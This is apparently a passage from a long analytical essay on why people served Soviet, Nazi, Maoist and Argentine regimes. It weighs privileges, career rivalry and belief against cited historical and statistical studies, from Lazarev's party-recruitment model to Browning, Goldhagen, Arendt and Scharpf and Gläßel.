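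The system can continue only if officials leave their posts. With 1,000 posts, ten-year terms and 10,000 activists, 100 posts fall vacant each year and one activist in a hundred is promoted. Five-year terms would double the odds but halve the value of each promotion, so the expected reward would stay at 600 roubles. Faster turnover therefore attracts more recruits only because people prefer to gain sooner rather than later. Officials accept limited terms only if the activists' work is worth more to them than staying in office longer.

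In this model, benefits for the whole population reduce the number of volunteers because they make it more comfortable not to serve. If workers' living standards rise from 200 to 300 roubles a month, the gap shrinks and the hope of a post is worth 480 roubles instead of 600. Aly, by contrast, credited the Nazi regime's support to general benefits, and the condition in the opening section treated them as neutral. The result holds only if officials do not also gain from the new benefit. A new public clinic fits this assumption fairly well, since senior officials already had their own clinics.

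Lazarev tested the model on nine Soviet republics from 1956 to 1968, using the number of new party candidates to measure how many people volunteered. Recruitment fell when shops sold more goods per worker, and having more doctors also seemed to reduce it. New housing made no clear difference. Recruitment rose with the number of paid party posts. In his estimates, 10 percent more posts went with roughly 3 to 7 percent more candidates. Average official salaries had a positive but uncertain effect.

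He suggests that low living standards mattered more than officials' pay because workers could see the state of the shops but could only guess what an official earned. A simpler explanation may be that his data captured officials' rewards poorly. Salaries were a minor part of what officials received, and he had to estimate most of the figures because party budgets gave a breakdown by republic for only three years. The test measures what pushed people out of ordinary work much better than what drew them to a post.

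Lazarev's model also treats the number of candidates as the result of workers' choices, though party committees decided whom to admit, and Lazarev himself suspects that growing pressure from Moscow brought the republics' rates closer together. The model also can't separate ambition from belief. A convinced Communist may enjoy the meetings and so have a low d, and he would join at odds that would put off a careerist.

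A party member's chance of promotion to paid office may have been better than the one in a hundred that Lazarev gives. He bases that figure on the share of members who were paid officials, about 1 percent, but this counts only those in office at any one time. If each official served ten years and members belonged for thirty, about three members in a hundred would hold such a post at some point. Many more would reach managerial jobs that normally required party membership.

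### Small differences in money

Surveys of pay show little of this. A common measure divides the earnings of a person nine-tenths of the way up the scale by those of a person one-tenth of the way up. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) cites estimates that this ratio was 5.55 in 1914, 3.66 in 1928 and 3.74 in 1934. It barely changed between 1928 and 1934, even though Stalin attacked equal pay and the party's pay cap ended in those years. Part of the reason may be that millions of low-paid peasants were entering factories and building sites at the same time. The ratio also doesn't capture changes within the top 1 percent, where most senior officials were.

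The larger problem is that the surveys measure income in roubles. Novokmet and colleagues say that monetary inequality under Communism was "to some extent artificially" low. In the invented example, the official earns twice as much as the worker without a pass, but what he consumes is worth three and a half times as much at market prices.

How much these privileges add to overall inequality depends on how many people had them. If 99 workers each earn 1 and one official earns 3, the official, who is the top 1 percent, has 2.9 percent of all income. If his privileges are worth another 3, his share rises to 5.7 percent. The survey therefore misses half of what he receives, but even his full share is far below the 20 to 25 percent that Novokmet and colleagues estimate for the top 1 percent in Russia today. To reach 20 percent, his privileges would have to be worth almost 22 times a worker's income.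 A few dozen people at the very top may have lived like that, but it is very unlikely that 1 percent of the population did.

Even a small difference can be a powerful incentive. Two rooms and a private kitchen could matter more to a family of five living in one room of a shared flat than any sum a London clerk might have hoped to earn.

### Whether the officials were a new class

Leon Trotsky, exiled by Stalin, argued in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) that a bureaucracy had taken power from the workers and was living off the state's property. He did not call it a class, because its members owned no factories and had no legal title to pass on. But he thought officials would sooner or later try to turn their control into ownership, because a privilege has only half its value if it cannot be left to one's children.

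Djilas went further and argued that party officials collectively owned the factories, whatever the law said. He had been one of Yugoslavia's most powerful Communists before the party removed him in 1954, and he was in prison when *The New Class* came out in 1957. He defined ownership as the right to use, enjoy and dispose of something. Party officials as a group decided how to use the factories, took a share of what they produced and let nobody else interfere.

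Shatz thinks Trotsky did not make clear where the bureaucracy had come from or what its power rested on. He also thinks Trotsky's wish to belittle Stalin conflicted with his wish to defend the revolution, which weakened the consistency of his argument. His objection to Djilas is the one about inheritance described in the previous section.

Figures from the end of the Soviet period support that objection. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that in 1990 Russia's public property was worth about three years' national income, while all private property was worth little more than one year's. Officials could leave their savings to their children, but not the factories they ran or their canteen passes.

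Djilas could answer that a class needs only to keep its hold on the property, even if its members change. The evidence on who became an official is mixed. Lazarev cites a Soviet study according to which 80 percent of party officials in the 1970s had risen from foreman by way of engineering school. Soviet researchers had every reason to emphasize humble origins, but the figure fits the earlier evidence on the workers promoted in the 1930s. Officials' children had an advantage in getting into the best institutes, which could lead to comfortable careers in diplomacy or research, though not necessarily to their father's post.

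For mobilization, the difference between the two theories matters more than the label, because officials whose privileges depended on their posts could not defy the ruler as owners could. This insecurity also gave officials a reason to prefer a system in which they could own property outright, as Trotsky had foreseen.

### What the privileges cost in goodwill

Rewards that attracted some people also caused resentment among others. After workers set production records in 1935, the government raised output norms across industry in 1936. A miner whose norm rose from seven tonnes to eight had to cut a seventh more coal for the same pay. Many workers blamed the record-breakers, and some insulted them, damaged their tools or beat them up.

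In *Popular Opinion in Stalin's Russia* (1997), Sarah Davies used party and secret police reports from Leningrad and found people complaining about officials' cars and closed shops and dividing society into "us" and "them". Police informers had the job of recording complaints, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how many people felt this way. They do show that people knew about the closed shops, although the amounts in officials' envelopes were secret.

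Secrecy about what officials received reduced resentment, but it also gave people less reason to work for a post. Privileges that everybody could see, such as a car or a block of flats by the river, attracted the ambitious more strongly but also angered everyone else more.

Boris Yeltsin used that anger. As the party's chief in Moscow from 1985, he travelled by bus, visited shops unannounced and criticized special privileges, though he had many himself. He lost the post in 1987 after clashing with the leadership. In March 1989, when Soviet voters could at last choose between candidates for a new parliament, he campaigned against officials' privileges and won his Moscow seat with about 89 percent of the vote. Many people also voted against the party for other reasons, and his dismissal had made him popular with them.

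## Competition for careers and the pull towards harsher action

A Soviet official could keep his flat and canteen pass by carrying out instructions. To win a better post he had to stand out from his rivals, and under a dictator he could often do that by going further than his instructions required. Some scholars trace part of the violence of the Nazi state to this kind of rivalry. Others think the most zealous officials were simply the strongest believers, and the same career can often support either reading.

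### Vague orders and rival offices

Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews for the SS, said at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had only obeyed orders. Breton and Wintrobe (1986) argue in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited* that the Nazi state relied much less on orders than he claimed.

In their model, a superior announces a general aim and lets several offices compete to serve it. *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004), a later article that adds examples to the model, describes officials as offering him "informal services", such as a new plan, extra effort or support against a rival. He repays them later with "informal payments", which can mean promotion, more staff or a freer hand. Neither side can enforce the bargain, so an official works hard only if he trusts his superior to repay him. An office that falls behind has to offer something bolder to catch up.

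In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told a meeting that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted from above, and that everyone had a duty to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish. The historian Ian Kershaw later made the phrase "working towards the Führer" central to his account of the regime.

Several agencies claimed a say in policy towards the Jews, including the Interior Ministry, the Foreign Office, Göring's economic staff and the SS. In August 1938 Eichmann opened the Central Office for Jewish Emigration in Vienna, which put all the officials an emigrant had to see in one building. Jewish applicants left with a passport but lost almost all their property. Eichmann's superiors copied the office in Berlin and Prague, and then in Amsterdam, where it later paid premiums for the capture of Jews in hiding. The SS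 promoted Eichmann from second lieutenant to lieutenant colonel in about four years.

In June 1940 Franz Rademacher of the Foreign Office proposed shipping Europe's Jews to Madagascar, a French colony. Eichmann's office responded in August with a longer plan, which put the island under SS control. Neither plan was carried out, because Britain still controlled the sea routes. But each office had tried to take control of policy toward the Jews by proposing a more sweeping measure than anyone had asked for.

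These cases are consistent with the model, but they don't show that it is right. *The bureaucracy of murder* describes its evidence as "anecdotal/empirical", and a test would compare offices that had many rivals with offices that had few. Explicit orders also mattered. In July 1942 Himmler ordered the removal of nearly all Jews from the central part of occupied Poland by the end of the year.

Rivalry pulls officials towards harsher action only if their superiors reward harshness. Hans Biebow, the German manager of the Łódź ghetto, made his name by turning it into a group of workshops for the army. This gave him an interest in keeping it open, and the ghetto lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. He also helped to send people to their deaths if they could not work.

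### Why rivals go further than either would alone

The effect of rivalry can be worked out with a model that economists use for lotteries and lobbying. Two officials run neighbouring districts and compete for one promotion, worth P to either of them. The first goes x units beyond his orders and the second y units. Each unit costs an official c in effort and guilt. Their superior tends to notice the more zealous man, so the first official's chance of promotion is x/(x + y). He chooses x to make this as large as possible:

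P × x/(x + y) − c × x.

He therefore goes further until P × y/(x + y)² = c. If both men have the same c, each ends up at P/(4c). With P at 40 and c at 1, both go 10 units beyond their orders and have an even chance of promotion. Their chances would also be even if both stopped at 1 unit, but either man could then raise his chance to five in six by going to 5, so neither can safely stop there.

| Officials competing | Each goes beyond orders by | Total |
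|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 36 |

With more rivals, each man does less because his chance of promotion is smaller, but together they do more, and the superior still hands out only one promotion. A precise order would limit the effect. If the superior asked for 5 units and gave no credit for more, both men would stop at 5.

In the model, belief affects c. Suppose one of the two men is a convinced Nazi who feels little guilt, so his c is 0.5. He goes nearly 18 units beyond his orders, the careerist goes nearly 9, and the believer wins the post two times in three. Neither man would have exceeded his orders without the prospect of promotion. But a historian who studied the men who were promoted would find mostly believers, and might conclude that ambition had little to do with their conduct.

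### The rush to join in 1933

Joining the Nazi Party was a much smaller step than organizing a deportation, but it was one way to show a willingness to cooperate. The party had 900,000 members when Hitler became chancellor and almost nine million by 1945, according to TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jürgen Falter. Well over a million people joined in the spring of 1933. Old members mocked them as the *Märzgefallene*, the "fallen of March", a name originally given to the dead of the 1848 revolution.

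Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, used an AI model to read 16.3 million images of Nazi Party membership cards, covering about 11 million people. A hand check of 1,000 cards agreed with the model on 92.1 percent of the entries. The cards show that the rush to join came in the weeks after the election of 5 March 1933, in which the Nazis won 44 percent of the vote. Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January had not set it off. The party had lost some two million votes in 1932, and until March many Germans could still expect him to fall as quickly as the chancellors before him.

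Once it was clear that the Nazis would stay in power, party membership was worth more. The more than a million people who joined within a few weeks are unlikely to have changed their convictions that quickly. Fear also grew, because the police had arrested Communist leaders after the Reichstag fire of 27 February 1933, and in April the government began to dismiss officials it considered unreliable. Civil servants and teachers, who were prominent among the new members, had jobs to lose as well as promotions to gain. Party leaders closed admissions on 1 May, citing opportunism. When they partly reopened the party in 1937, a second wave joined.

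Neighbours also influenced each other. After March 1933 the party's share of the population grew by about 3 percentage points more in places where it already had members than in places where it had none, and by almost another point if one of those members was a teacher. A farmer who followed the village teacher into the party probably did not expect a post. Places with a Nazi teacher may already have been friendlier to the party, and Bosshart and colleagues treat the link as descriptive.

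The Harvard Gazette's article on the study, *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026), describes the later members as largely "ordinary men" drawn in by propaganda and social pressure. The cards are weak evidence for that, since they record occupations, addresses and dates but not reasons for joining. For motives, the study uses 580 short autobiographies that party members wrote for a prize competition in 1934. In these, 63 percent gave national renewal as a cause of joining, 53 percent social belonging, 49 percent anti-Communism, 29 percent economic hardship and 26 percent antisemitism. The study had no category for career hopes, and members competing for a prize were unlikely to write that they had joined to get a better job. The writers were also mostly early members, so the essays reveal little about the newcomers of March 1933.

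### Whether membership paid

*Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich* (Blum and de Bromhead, 2019) used the records of roughly 10,000 military conscripts to compare each man's occupation with his father's. It found that members of Nazi organizations had climbed further than non-members, as we would expect if people joined for their careers.

The two economists then looked at the jobs the men had trained for early in their careers, and found that these accounted for the difference. The men who later joined had already been moving up. *Rise and fall in the Third Reich*, published in The Conversation, reports that this was true of the party, the SS, the SA (the party's storm troopers) and the Hitler Youth.

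An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 men, 300 are climbers, who trained for better jobs than their fathers had. Of these climbers, 60 percent will end up above their fathers, compared with only 20 percent of the other 700 men. Party membership doesn't affect anyone's career, but 40 percent of the climbers join, compared with only 20 percent of the others.

| | Members | Non-members |
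|---|---|---|
| Climbers | 120 | 180 |
| Others | 140 | 560 |
| Men who rose above their fathers | 100 | 220 |
| Share who rose | 38% | 30% |

The members look more successful although the party did nothing for them.

The study is good evidence that the party did not generally give people better jobs for joining. It cannot rule out other rewards, because the records do not show money or favours. Conscripts also poorly represent the senior officials and local party bosses who gained the most. The result is weaker evidence about motives than about outcomes, since men who were already rising may have joined because they mistakenly thought membership would help them.

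### The policemen who could decline

On 13 July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg, surrounded the Polish village of Józefów. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told the men they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the battalion's history from postwar interrogations in *Ordinary Men* (1992). He estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped after starting. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

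Trapp did not punish the men who declined, so Józefów comes closer than almost any other episode to the second test in the opening section, in which F disappears. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, a reserve officer who refused, told investigators that promotion had not mattered to him because he had a prosperous timber business to go back to. Another man said he was a craftsman with his own business and did not mind if his police career failed. The company captains, by contrast, were young career policemen who wanted to advance.

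One of those captains, Wolfgang Hoffmann, suffered stomach cramps that tended to start before his company's killing operations. He stayed in bed but tried to hide the illness from his superiors to keep his command. When Trapp had him removed, Hoffmann protested and asked for his honour to be restored. Browning thinks the killing itself was causing the cramps. If so, Hoffmann's ambition kept him in a job that was making him ill.

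But most of the men who did shoot were also reservists, former dock workers, drivers and clerks with no police career to protect. Freedom from ambition may have made refusal easier for Buchmann, but it cannot explain why he refused when hundreds of others in the same position did not. Browning puts more weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Many of those who declined said they were too weak, which avoided criticizing the others.

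The statements come from the 1960s and have the usual bias of postwar testimony. The men who refused to shoot faced less danger in court than those who shot, which makes their remarks about careers more believable. Still, Buchmann's comment on the captains is one officer's opinion of two others.

### Goldhagen's objection

Daniel Goldhagen, an American political scientist, used the same interrogation records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and came to the opposite conclusion. He argues that most Germans had long held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were a danger that had to be removed from society, and that the men of the battalion killed because they thought it right. He rejects careerism as a motive for the reason just given, that most of the killers had no career at stake. He also points out that policemen beat and humiliated people they were about to shoot,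 and that some posed for photographs with their victims, though none of this could have earned them a promotion.

The cruelty is his best evidence, because pay, fear or conformity alone do not easily explain it. An ambitious man might shoot because his captain was watching, but he had no need to torment his victims first.

Goldhagen discards testimony in which the men excused themselves unless other evidence confirms it. Browning replied that this rule largely determines the result in advance, because it removes most statements of reluctance and keeps those that show zeal. He also pointed out that the battalion included fourteen policemen from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in the political culture that Goldhagen blames. The evidence about them is thin, but it suggests that they behaved much like the rest.

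Browning and Goldhagen used the same few hundred statements to explain why the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 acted as they did. About a quarter of the rank and file in Browning's sample belonged to the party, a high proportion for men mostly of working-class background. Career interest probably mattered a good deal to the officers and hardly at all to the reservists. The two historians disagree about whether the reservists acted from hatred or conformity.

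### Eichmann in Jerusalem and in Buenos Aires

Eichmann was clearly ambitious, but whether he had other motives is disputed. Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who had fled the Nazis, attended part of his trial and wrote *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She described a man who spoke in clichés and complained at length about never having been made a full colonel. Apart from "an extraordinary diligence in looking out for his personal advancement", she wrote, he had no motives at all. Her phrase "the banality of evil" refers to this. She did not mean it as a defence of Eichmann, and agreed that he should hang.

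The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth challenged this portrait in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011, in English 2014). Eichmann had lived in Argentina under a false name since 1950. In 1957 he had months of recorded conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, and a circle of Nazi sympathizers. He told them he had been an idealist, not an ordinary taker of orders. He regretted that the Germans had not killed all 10.3 million Jews counted in an SS statistician's report. Stangneth also collected hundreds of pages he wrote in those years. She concludes that he played the dull clerk in Jerusalem to save his life.

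He did not speak to a neutral audience in either place. In Jerusalem he risked hanging if the judges took him for a fanatic, and in Buenos Aires he wanted the respect of old comrades. The handwritten pages only reduce this problem, because he meant some of them for publication. His statements from 1957 are also indirect evidence of his motives in 1941.

Eichmann's conduct during the war may be a better guide to his motives. His last promotion came in November 1941, before most of the deportations, and he worked just as energetically over the next three years. He could still hope to become a colonel, so this is weak evidence of conviction. Stronger evidence comes from the autumn of 1944, when Himmler was looking for a way to negotiate with the Western Allies and wanted to slow or stop the killing. Eichmann nevertheless drove tens of thousands of Budapest's Jews towards the Austrian border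 on foot. It is uncertain when Himmler's instructions reached him, but an official who cared only for advancement would have paid close attention to the man who decided SS promotions. Arendt knew about this episode and explained that Eichmann treated Hitler's will as a higher law than Himmler's orders, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that he had no motive but his career.

In 2004 the historian David Cesarani took a middle position, arguing that Eichmann became a fanatical antisemite through his work and training in the SS and was not one when he joined. This resembles Przeworski's suggestion that belief can follow action, and it would make Eichmann's ambition and hatred stages of the same career.

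### Grain and rank in Mao's China

Researchers have also measured career pressure statistically, though in other dictatorships. One study covers Mao Zedong's China, which Wintrobe also counts as totalitarian. During the Great Leap Forward, launched in 1958, Communist officials announced record harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those figures. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed, but some provinces suffered much more than others.

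Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked for an explanation in the ranks of the provincial leaders. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, who could attend but not vote. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, a blog post on the article, explains why this could matter. The Politburo, above the Central Committee, had only about 20 members, most of them veterans of the founding years, the Long March or the guerrilla wars, so a full member without that background could hardly rise further. An alternate could still gain the much greater privileges and status of full membership, so he had more reason to impress Mao with the grain he delivered.

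Kung and Chen found that the excess procurement ratio, their measure of how much grain officials took beyond a normal share, was about 3 percent higher in provinces under alternate members than in provinces under full members. This difference was associated with roughly 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people, or about 33,000 deaths in a province of 30 million. They reported that political rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

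These numbers can no longer be relied on. In its *Expression of Concern* (2023), the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. These may include misreported statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators, and the original data are unavailable. The journal directed readers to two re-examinations from 2014, one by Kung himself.

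*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compares provincial leaders just above and just below the cutoff between full and alternate membership of the Central Committee. The gap in grain procurement between these two groups was three times as large as the gap between all full and all alternate members. The narrower comparison is better because leaders so close to the cutoff should have differed in little except their rank. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so only a handful of leaders can have been that close.

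The case of Li Jingquan, who ran Sichuan, also fits the theory badly. He was already a full member of the Central Committee and joined the Politburo in May 1958. Sichuan was among the provinces with the highest death tolls. Li may have acted out of gratitude, belief in Mao or hope of rising further, but he was not an alternate trying to get a full seat. It remains plausible that career hopes made the famine worse, but the original study should not count as evidence for this.

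### Officers with poor grades in Argentina

The Argentine evidence is much stronger. The generals who seized power in March 1976 did not try to mobilize the whole population as Hitler and Stalin had, so their regime was not totalitarian, but they too needed people for work that others avoided. Much of this work fell to Intelligence Battalion 601, an army unit that spied on, kidnapped and killed alleged subversives. For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel collected the career records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975 and could have served in the battalion, of whom 152 did.

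The army promoted officers largely by merit and retired those it repeatedly passed over. Cadets who finished near the bottom of their class rarely got into the staff colleges, and without that training they usually had to retire at a middle rank. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that such men had the most to gain from unpleasant work, because better-placed officers avoided it and doing it showed commitment.

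An average infantry officer had an estimated 2.5 percent probability of joining the battalion if he came top of his class and 9 percent if he came last. That is an increase of 260 percent, though the article reports 360 percent. The battalion's members served on average 16 months longer than officers with similar grades who never joined, and retired at higher ranks. Commanders tended to put the weakest graduates into the department that carried out the kidnappings. Inside the battalion, grades no longer affected promotion.

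This evidence is unusually complete because it covers nearly everyone who could have joined, not just those who did. The effect is modest, however. Even among officers who came last, more than nine in ten did not join, and the statistical models explain very little of who did.

It is also hard to tell officers who volunteered from those who were assigned. Officers could request a unit each year, but the general staff decided. If the staff sent weak officers to a unit nobody else wanted, the same pattern would appear even if those officers had no ambition. Grades may also reflect something besides career prospects, because they depended partly on a cadet's disciplinary record.

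The study measures belief only through an officer's branch of the army. Infantry officers tended to be nationalists of modest background, while cavalry officers usually came from wealthier and more liberal families. At the same grades, an infantry officer had almost three times a cavalry officer's odds of joining the battalion. Finishing last instead of first multiplied the odds by nearly four. If branch is a fair sign of political conviction, belief and career pressure both made men more likely to join, by roughly similar amounts. But branch also reflects social class, and Scharpf and Gläßel think the result suggests that officers without connections were more willing to join.

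They have since extended the argument in a book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, which adds case studies from Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia. In *The secret police playbook*, a post introducing the book, they write that most people assume such organizations recruit true believers and that their findings contradict this. The Argentine data show that career pressure helps to predict who does the dirty work, but not that the men who did it lacked conviction, which military academy grades cannot measure.

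Nazi Germany fits the pattern only in part. Scharpf and Gläßel, citing the historian George Browder, note that some policemen applied to the Gestapo because older colleagues were blocking their promotion. But the SS attracted many high achievers. Bosshart and colleagues found that its members were younger and better educated than other party members, and often had university degrees. Of the SS members with a photograph on their party card, 39.4 percent wore Nazi insignia in it, compared with 29.5 percent of party members generally. The researchers treat the insignia as a sign of commitment, but some members may have worn it out of ambition.

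## How loyal the beneficiaries were when the rewards stopped

A careerist and a believer may behave the same way while a regime is still promoting people. They should start to differ once the rewards stop, which is the third test in the opening section. Germany came close to that point between the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943 and the surrender in May 1945. Life got steadily worse and fewer and fewer people expected to win, but most soldiers and officials carried on.

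### What was left to gain

The rewards did not all stop at once. The state went on paying allowances to soldiers' families, though there was less and less to buy with the money. The historian Nathan Stoltzfus notes that Hitler kept removing causes of popular unrest after Stalingrad, even as some parts of the regime increased terror. Because fear and rewards were both changing, people's loyalty in 1943 cannot show how they responded to the loss of rewards alone.

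By early 1945 little remained to gain. The Red Army was overrunning the estates Hitler had given his generals, and nobody could expect a people's car or a farm in Ukraine. *Into Dust*, Evans's review of Ian Kershaw's *The End*, describes bombed cities where gas, water and electricity were intermittent and people had to concentrate on staying alive. On 23 February 1945 the finance minister, Schwerin von Krosigk, proposed higher taxes on these utilities, among other things, arguing that the increase would do little harm because much of the population had been without a regular supply for months.

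The German army kept fighting. According to HistoryNet, more than five million German servicemen died in the war, about 2.6 million of them after July 1944.

### Terror, the Red Army and faith in Hitler

Military courts condemned at least 30,000 German soldiers to death for desertion, defeatism and similar offences, and firing squads shot around 20,000, compared with 150 condemned and 48 executed in the First World War. Evans adds that patrols checked papers in streets and stations, and a deserter they caught faced certain death. But he cites an estimate that a quarter of a million men had deserted before the final months of the war. If both figures are right, the army executed fewer than one deserter in ten, but the men who stayed could not know this and acted on the risk they imagined.

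Civilians faced similar violence. On 3 April 1945 Himmler ordered that all males be shot in any house that showed a white flag. In Heilbronn a local party leader drove into a street where several white flags were hanging and had his men shoot everyone in sight. People had put the flags out to welcome the Americans, which suggests that only fear of the party had kept many of them from giving up sooner. But this kind of fear cannot explain why men carried out the shootings.

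Soldiers and civilians also feared the Red Army, whose troops raped and killed as they advanced. German military courts operated on both fronts, but captivity was much less dangerous in the west. The National's *The End*, another review of Kershaw, points out that German soldiers fought tenaciously there too, so fear of the Soviets cannot be the whole explanation. It probably mattered more towards the end. In April 1945 more than 300,000 men surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, while units in the east were trying to fight their way west to be captured there. The troops in the Ruhr were surrounded, however, and might have surrendered to any enemy.

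Among soldiers interrogated by the western Allies, the share who professed loyalty to Hitler fell from 62 percent in January 1945 to 21 percent by the end of March. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because surrenders were becoming more common, and a man who decides to surrender is less likely to be a believer than one whose position is overrun. Soldiers could also lose faith in Hitler and keep fighting for Germany. Evans thinks Kershaw gives too little weight to nationalism, especially among officers, who often meant it when they said they were protecting German civilization from Bolshevism.

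Many officials seem to have continued out of habit. After the war, a senior official of the Reich Chancellery could not understand why anyone asked him about having continued. He said that as a long-serving civil servant he owed loyalty to the state. His answer resembles that of the Cuban dean who taught Marx because it was in the program.

Kershaw puts most weight on the way Hitler had arranged power. The Irish Times' *Why did Germany fight on?* summarizes his argument that Hitler's popularity was in "free fall", but he alone decided war policy, and the Gauleiters and ministers who depended on him carried it out. In Italy, the Fascist Grand Council had voted against Mussolini in July 1943 and the king had dismissed him. Germany had no such council, and its cabinet had not met for years. This explains why the leaders did not stop the war, but not why ordinary soldiers kept fighting. They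 may simply have expected to be shot if they deserted.

### Whether shared crimes kept people loyal

On 4 October 1943 Himmler spoke openly to senior SS officers in Posen, in occupied Poland, about the murder of the Jews. He gave similar speeches to the Gauleiters and other party leaders two days later and to army officers at Sonthofen in May 1944. In *Ordinary Germans and the 'Final Solution'*, Evans argues that the speeches were partly meant to remind the listeners that they were accomplices, so that they would fight to the end. Himmler called the killing a glorious page of history that nobody would ever write, which implied that he knew how the rest of the world would see it.

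Olson's reasoning makes it hard to see how complicity could have kept ordinary soldiers fighting. A man who feared punishment after a defeat had reason to hope for victory, but victory was part of the collective benefit, G, and he could not bring it about with one rifle. He might have been wiser to let others fight while he burned his papers. A family living in a deported neighbour's flat likewise had reason to hope for victory but could not bring it about.

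Complicity gives a person a private reason to stay loyal only if it keeps him from leaving safely. Many men of the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, had their blood group tattooed under the left arm, which let captors identify them. They therefore had less to gain from surrender than an ordinary conscript did. Complicity could also matter more directly among the few dozen men at the top, because one of them might have been able to remove Hitler and begin talks.

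The suicides of 1945 fit this account. Evans reports that 10 percent of the army's generals, 14 percent of air force generals and 20 percent of the Gauleiters killed themselves. Some feared being put on trial, but others thought life was meaningless without Hitler, so devotion may explain the suicides as much as guilt does.

The conduct of some leaders is evidence against this. In April 1945 Himmler tried to negotiate with the western Allies behind Hitler's back. Arthur Greiser, the Gauleiter of the region around Posen, called on its people to defend it to the last and then fled. Both men had organized mass murder, yet both tried to save themselves when they thought they could. A better test would compare commanders of the same rank on the same front to see whether those who had taken part in killings surrendered later than those who had not.

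Among the wider population, complicity seems to have come more from what people knew than from what they owned. After Red Army soldiers killed civilians in the East Prussian village of Nemmersdorf in October 1944, the security police heard people in Stuttgart say that Germans had slaughtered Jews in their thousands and had shown the enemy what to do to Germans. David Bankier finds in *The Germans and the Holocaust* that large sections of the population knew of or suspected the murders, and that most people apparently avoided learning more. They feared punishment, felt guilty and denied responsibility all at once. These feelings could make people dread defeat, but they could just as well make them keep quiet and wait. People who had bought nothing at an auction shared this dread, so it is poor evidence that plunder tied people to the regime.

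### Recruits who come for the pay

Material rewards can attract recruits who have no loyalty to the cause. In *Inside Rebellion*, the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein divides rebel recruits into "investors", who accept hardship now for the sake of a later victory, and "consumers", who want their reward at once. Recruits know which type they are, but their leaders do not, and a consumer can easily claim to believe in the cause.

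A poor movement can offer only danger and promises, so consumers, who join for material rewards, stay at home. A movement with drug money or a foreign patron can attract them by paying immediately. Suppose that joining costs each person in a district 6, that 50 investors, who believe in the cause, get a satisfaction of 8 from serving it, and that 200 consumers get none. A movement that pays nothing recruits the 50 investors. One that pays 7 recruits all 250, but four out of five have come only for the money. Weinstein's article *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) calls this a rebel "resource curse". Nazi leaders had a similar worry when they closed the party to new members in May 1933.

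Weinstein argues that leaders who depend on consumers, the recruits who join for quick material gain, must let them steal or lose them. Civilians who have been robbed then stop cooperating, and the fighters become more violent towards them. He compared four groups in three countries, using interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians. The National Resistance Army in Uganda had little money, relied on ethnic ties and on the whole behaved with restraint. Renamo, a foreign-backed rebel army in Mozambique, robbed, raped and mutilated villagers. In Peru, the national organization of the Shining Path, a Maoist movement, killed many people but chose its victims and punished its members' mistakes. Its committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley, which lived off the drug trade, became indiscriminate in its violence. The two Peruvian groups make the most useful comparison because they shared a country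 and an ideology.

Weinstein makes clear that all of these were civil wars against fairly weak states, and his theory concerns rebels trying to take over a government. Totalitarian rulers already controlled a government, so they could punish a consumer who left and, if they wanted to, use their police to control looting. A state that pays opportunists may therefore suffer less from their lack of commitment than a rebel army does, at least until its police stop working.

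Colombia provides better evidence on what happens when the money runs short. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* uses Defence Ministry records of more than 19,000 people who deserted from the FARC, a Communist rebel army, between 2002 and 2017. The FARC earned much of its income from coca, the raw material of cocaine, which sold for dollars, so the same cocaine brought in fewer pesos when the dollar fell. The paper compares regions where the FARC had long been active with other regions. For each 1,000 pesos the dollar fell, there were about 2.4 more desertions a month in each FARC region. The average was 3.1. Desertions in FARC regions also roughly doubled in the three months after the army rescued prominent hostages, and rose almost as much after it killed a senior leader.

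Fighters in Colombia could not influence the exchange rate, so desertion is unlikely to have caused the fall in the FARC's income. But the FARC generally paid its fighters no wages. The loss of money may have worsened their food and supplies, reduced their hope of winning and weakened the group's power to catch deserters, all at the same time. Only 2.6 percent of the deserters said they had left because of broken promises, while 32 percent mentioned abuse within the group and another 32 percent a wish to change their lives.

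Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015), in *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, used a survey of former Colombian fighters to compare rebels who had switched to the right-wing militias with rebels whom the army had captured. Those who had first joined the rebels out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely as the others to have switched sides rather than been captured. Those who had joined for ideological reasons were over 80 percent less likely to have done so.

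The survey also appears to show that men who joined out of need stayed if their unit took goods from peasants by force, while ideological recruits left. This would support Weinstein, but it rests on very few people. Of the 582 respondents, 6.5 percent reported such looting and 17 percent had joined out of need. If the two were unrelated, only six or seven men would have fallen into both groups. Some of the estimates imply that one factor multiplied the odds by more than 100,000, which is not believable.

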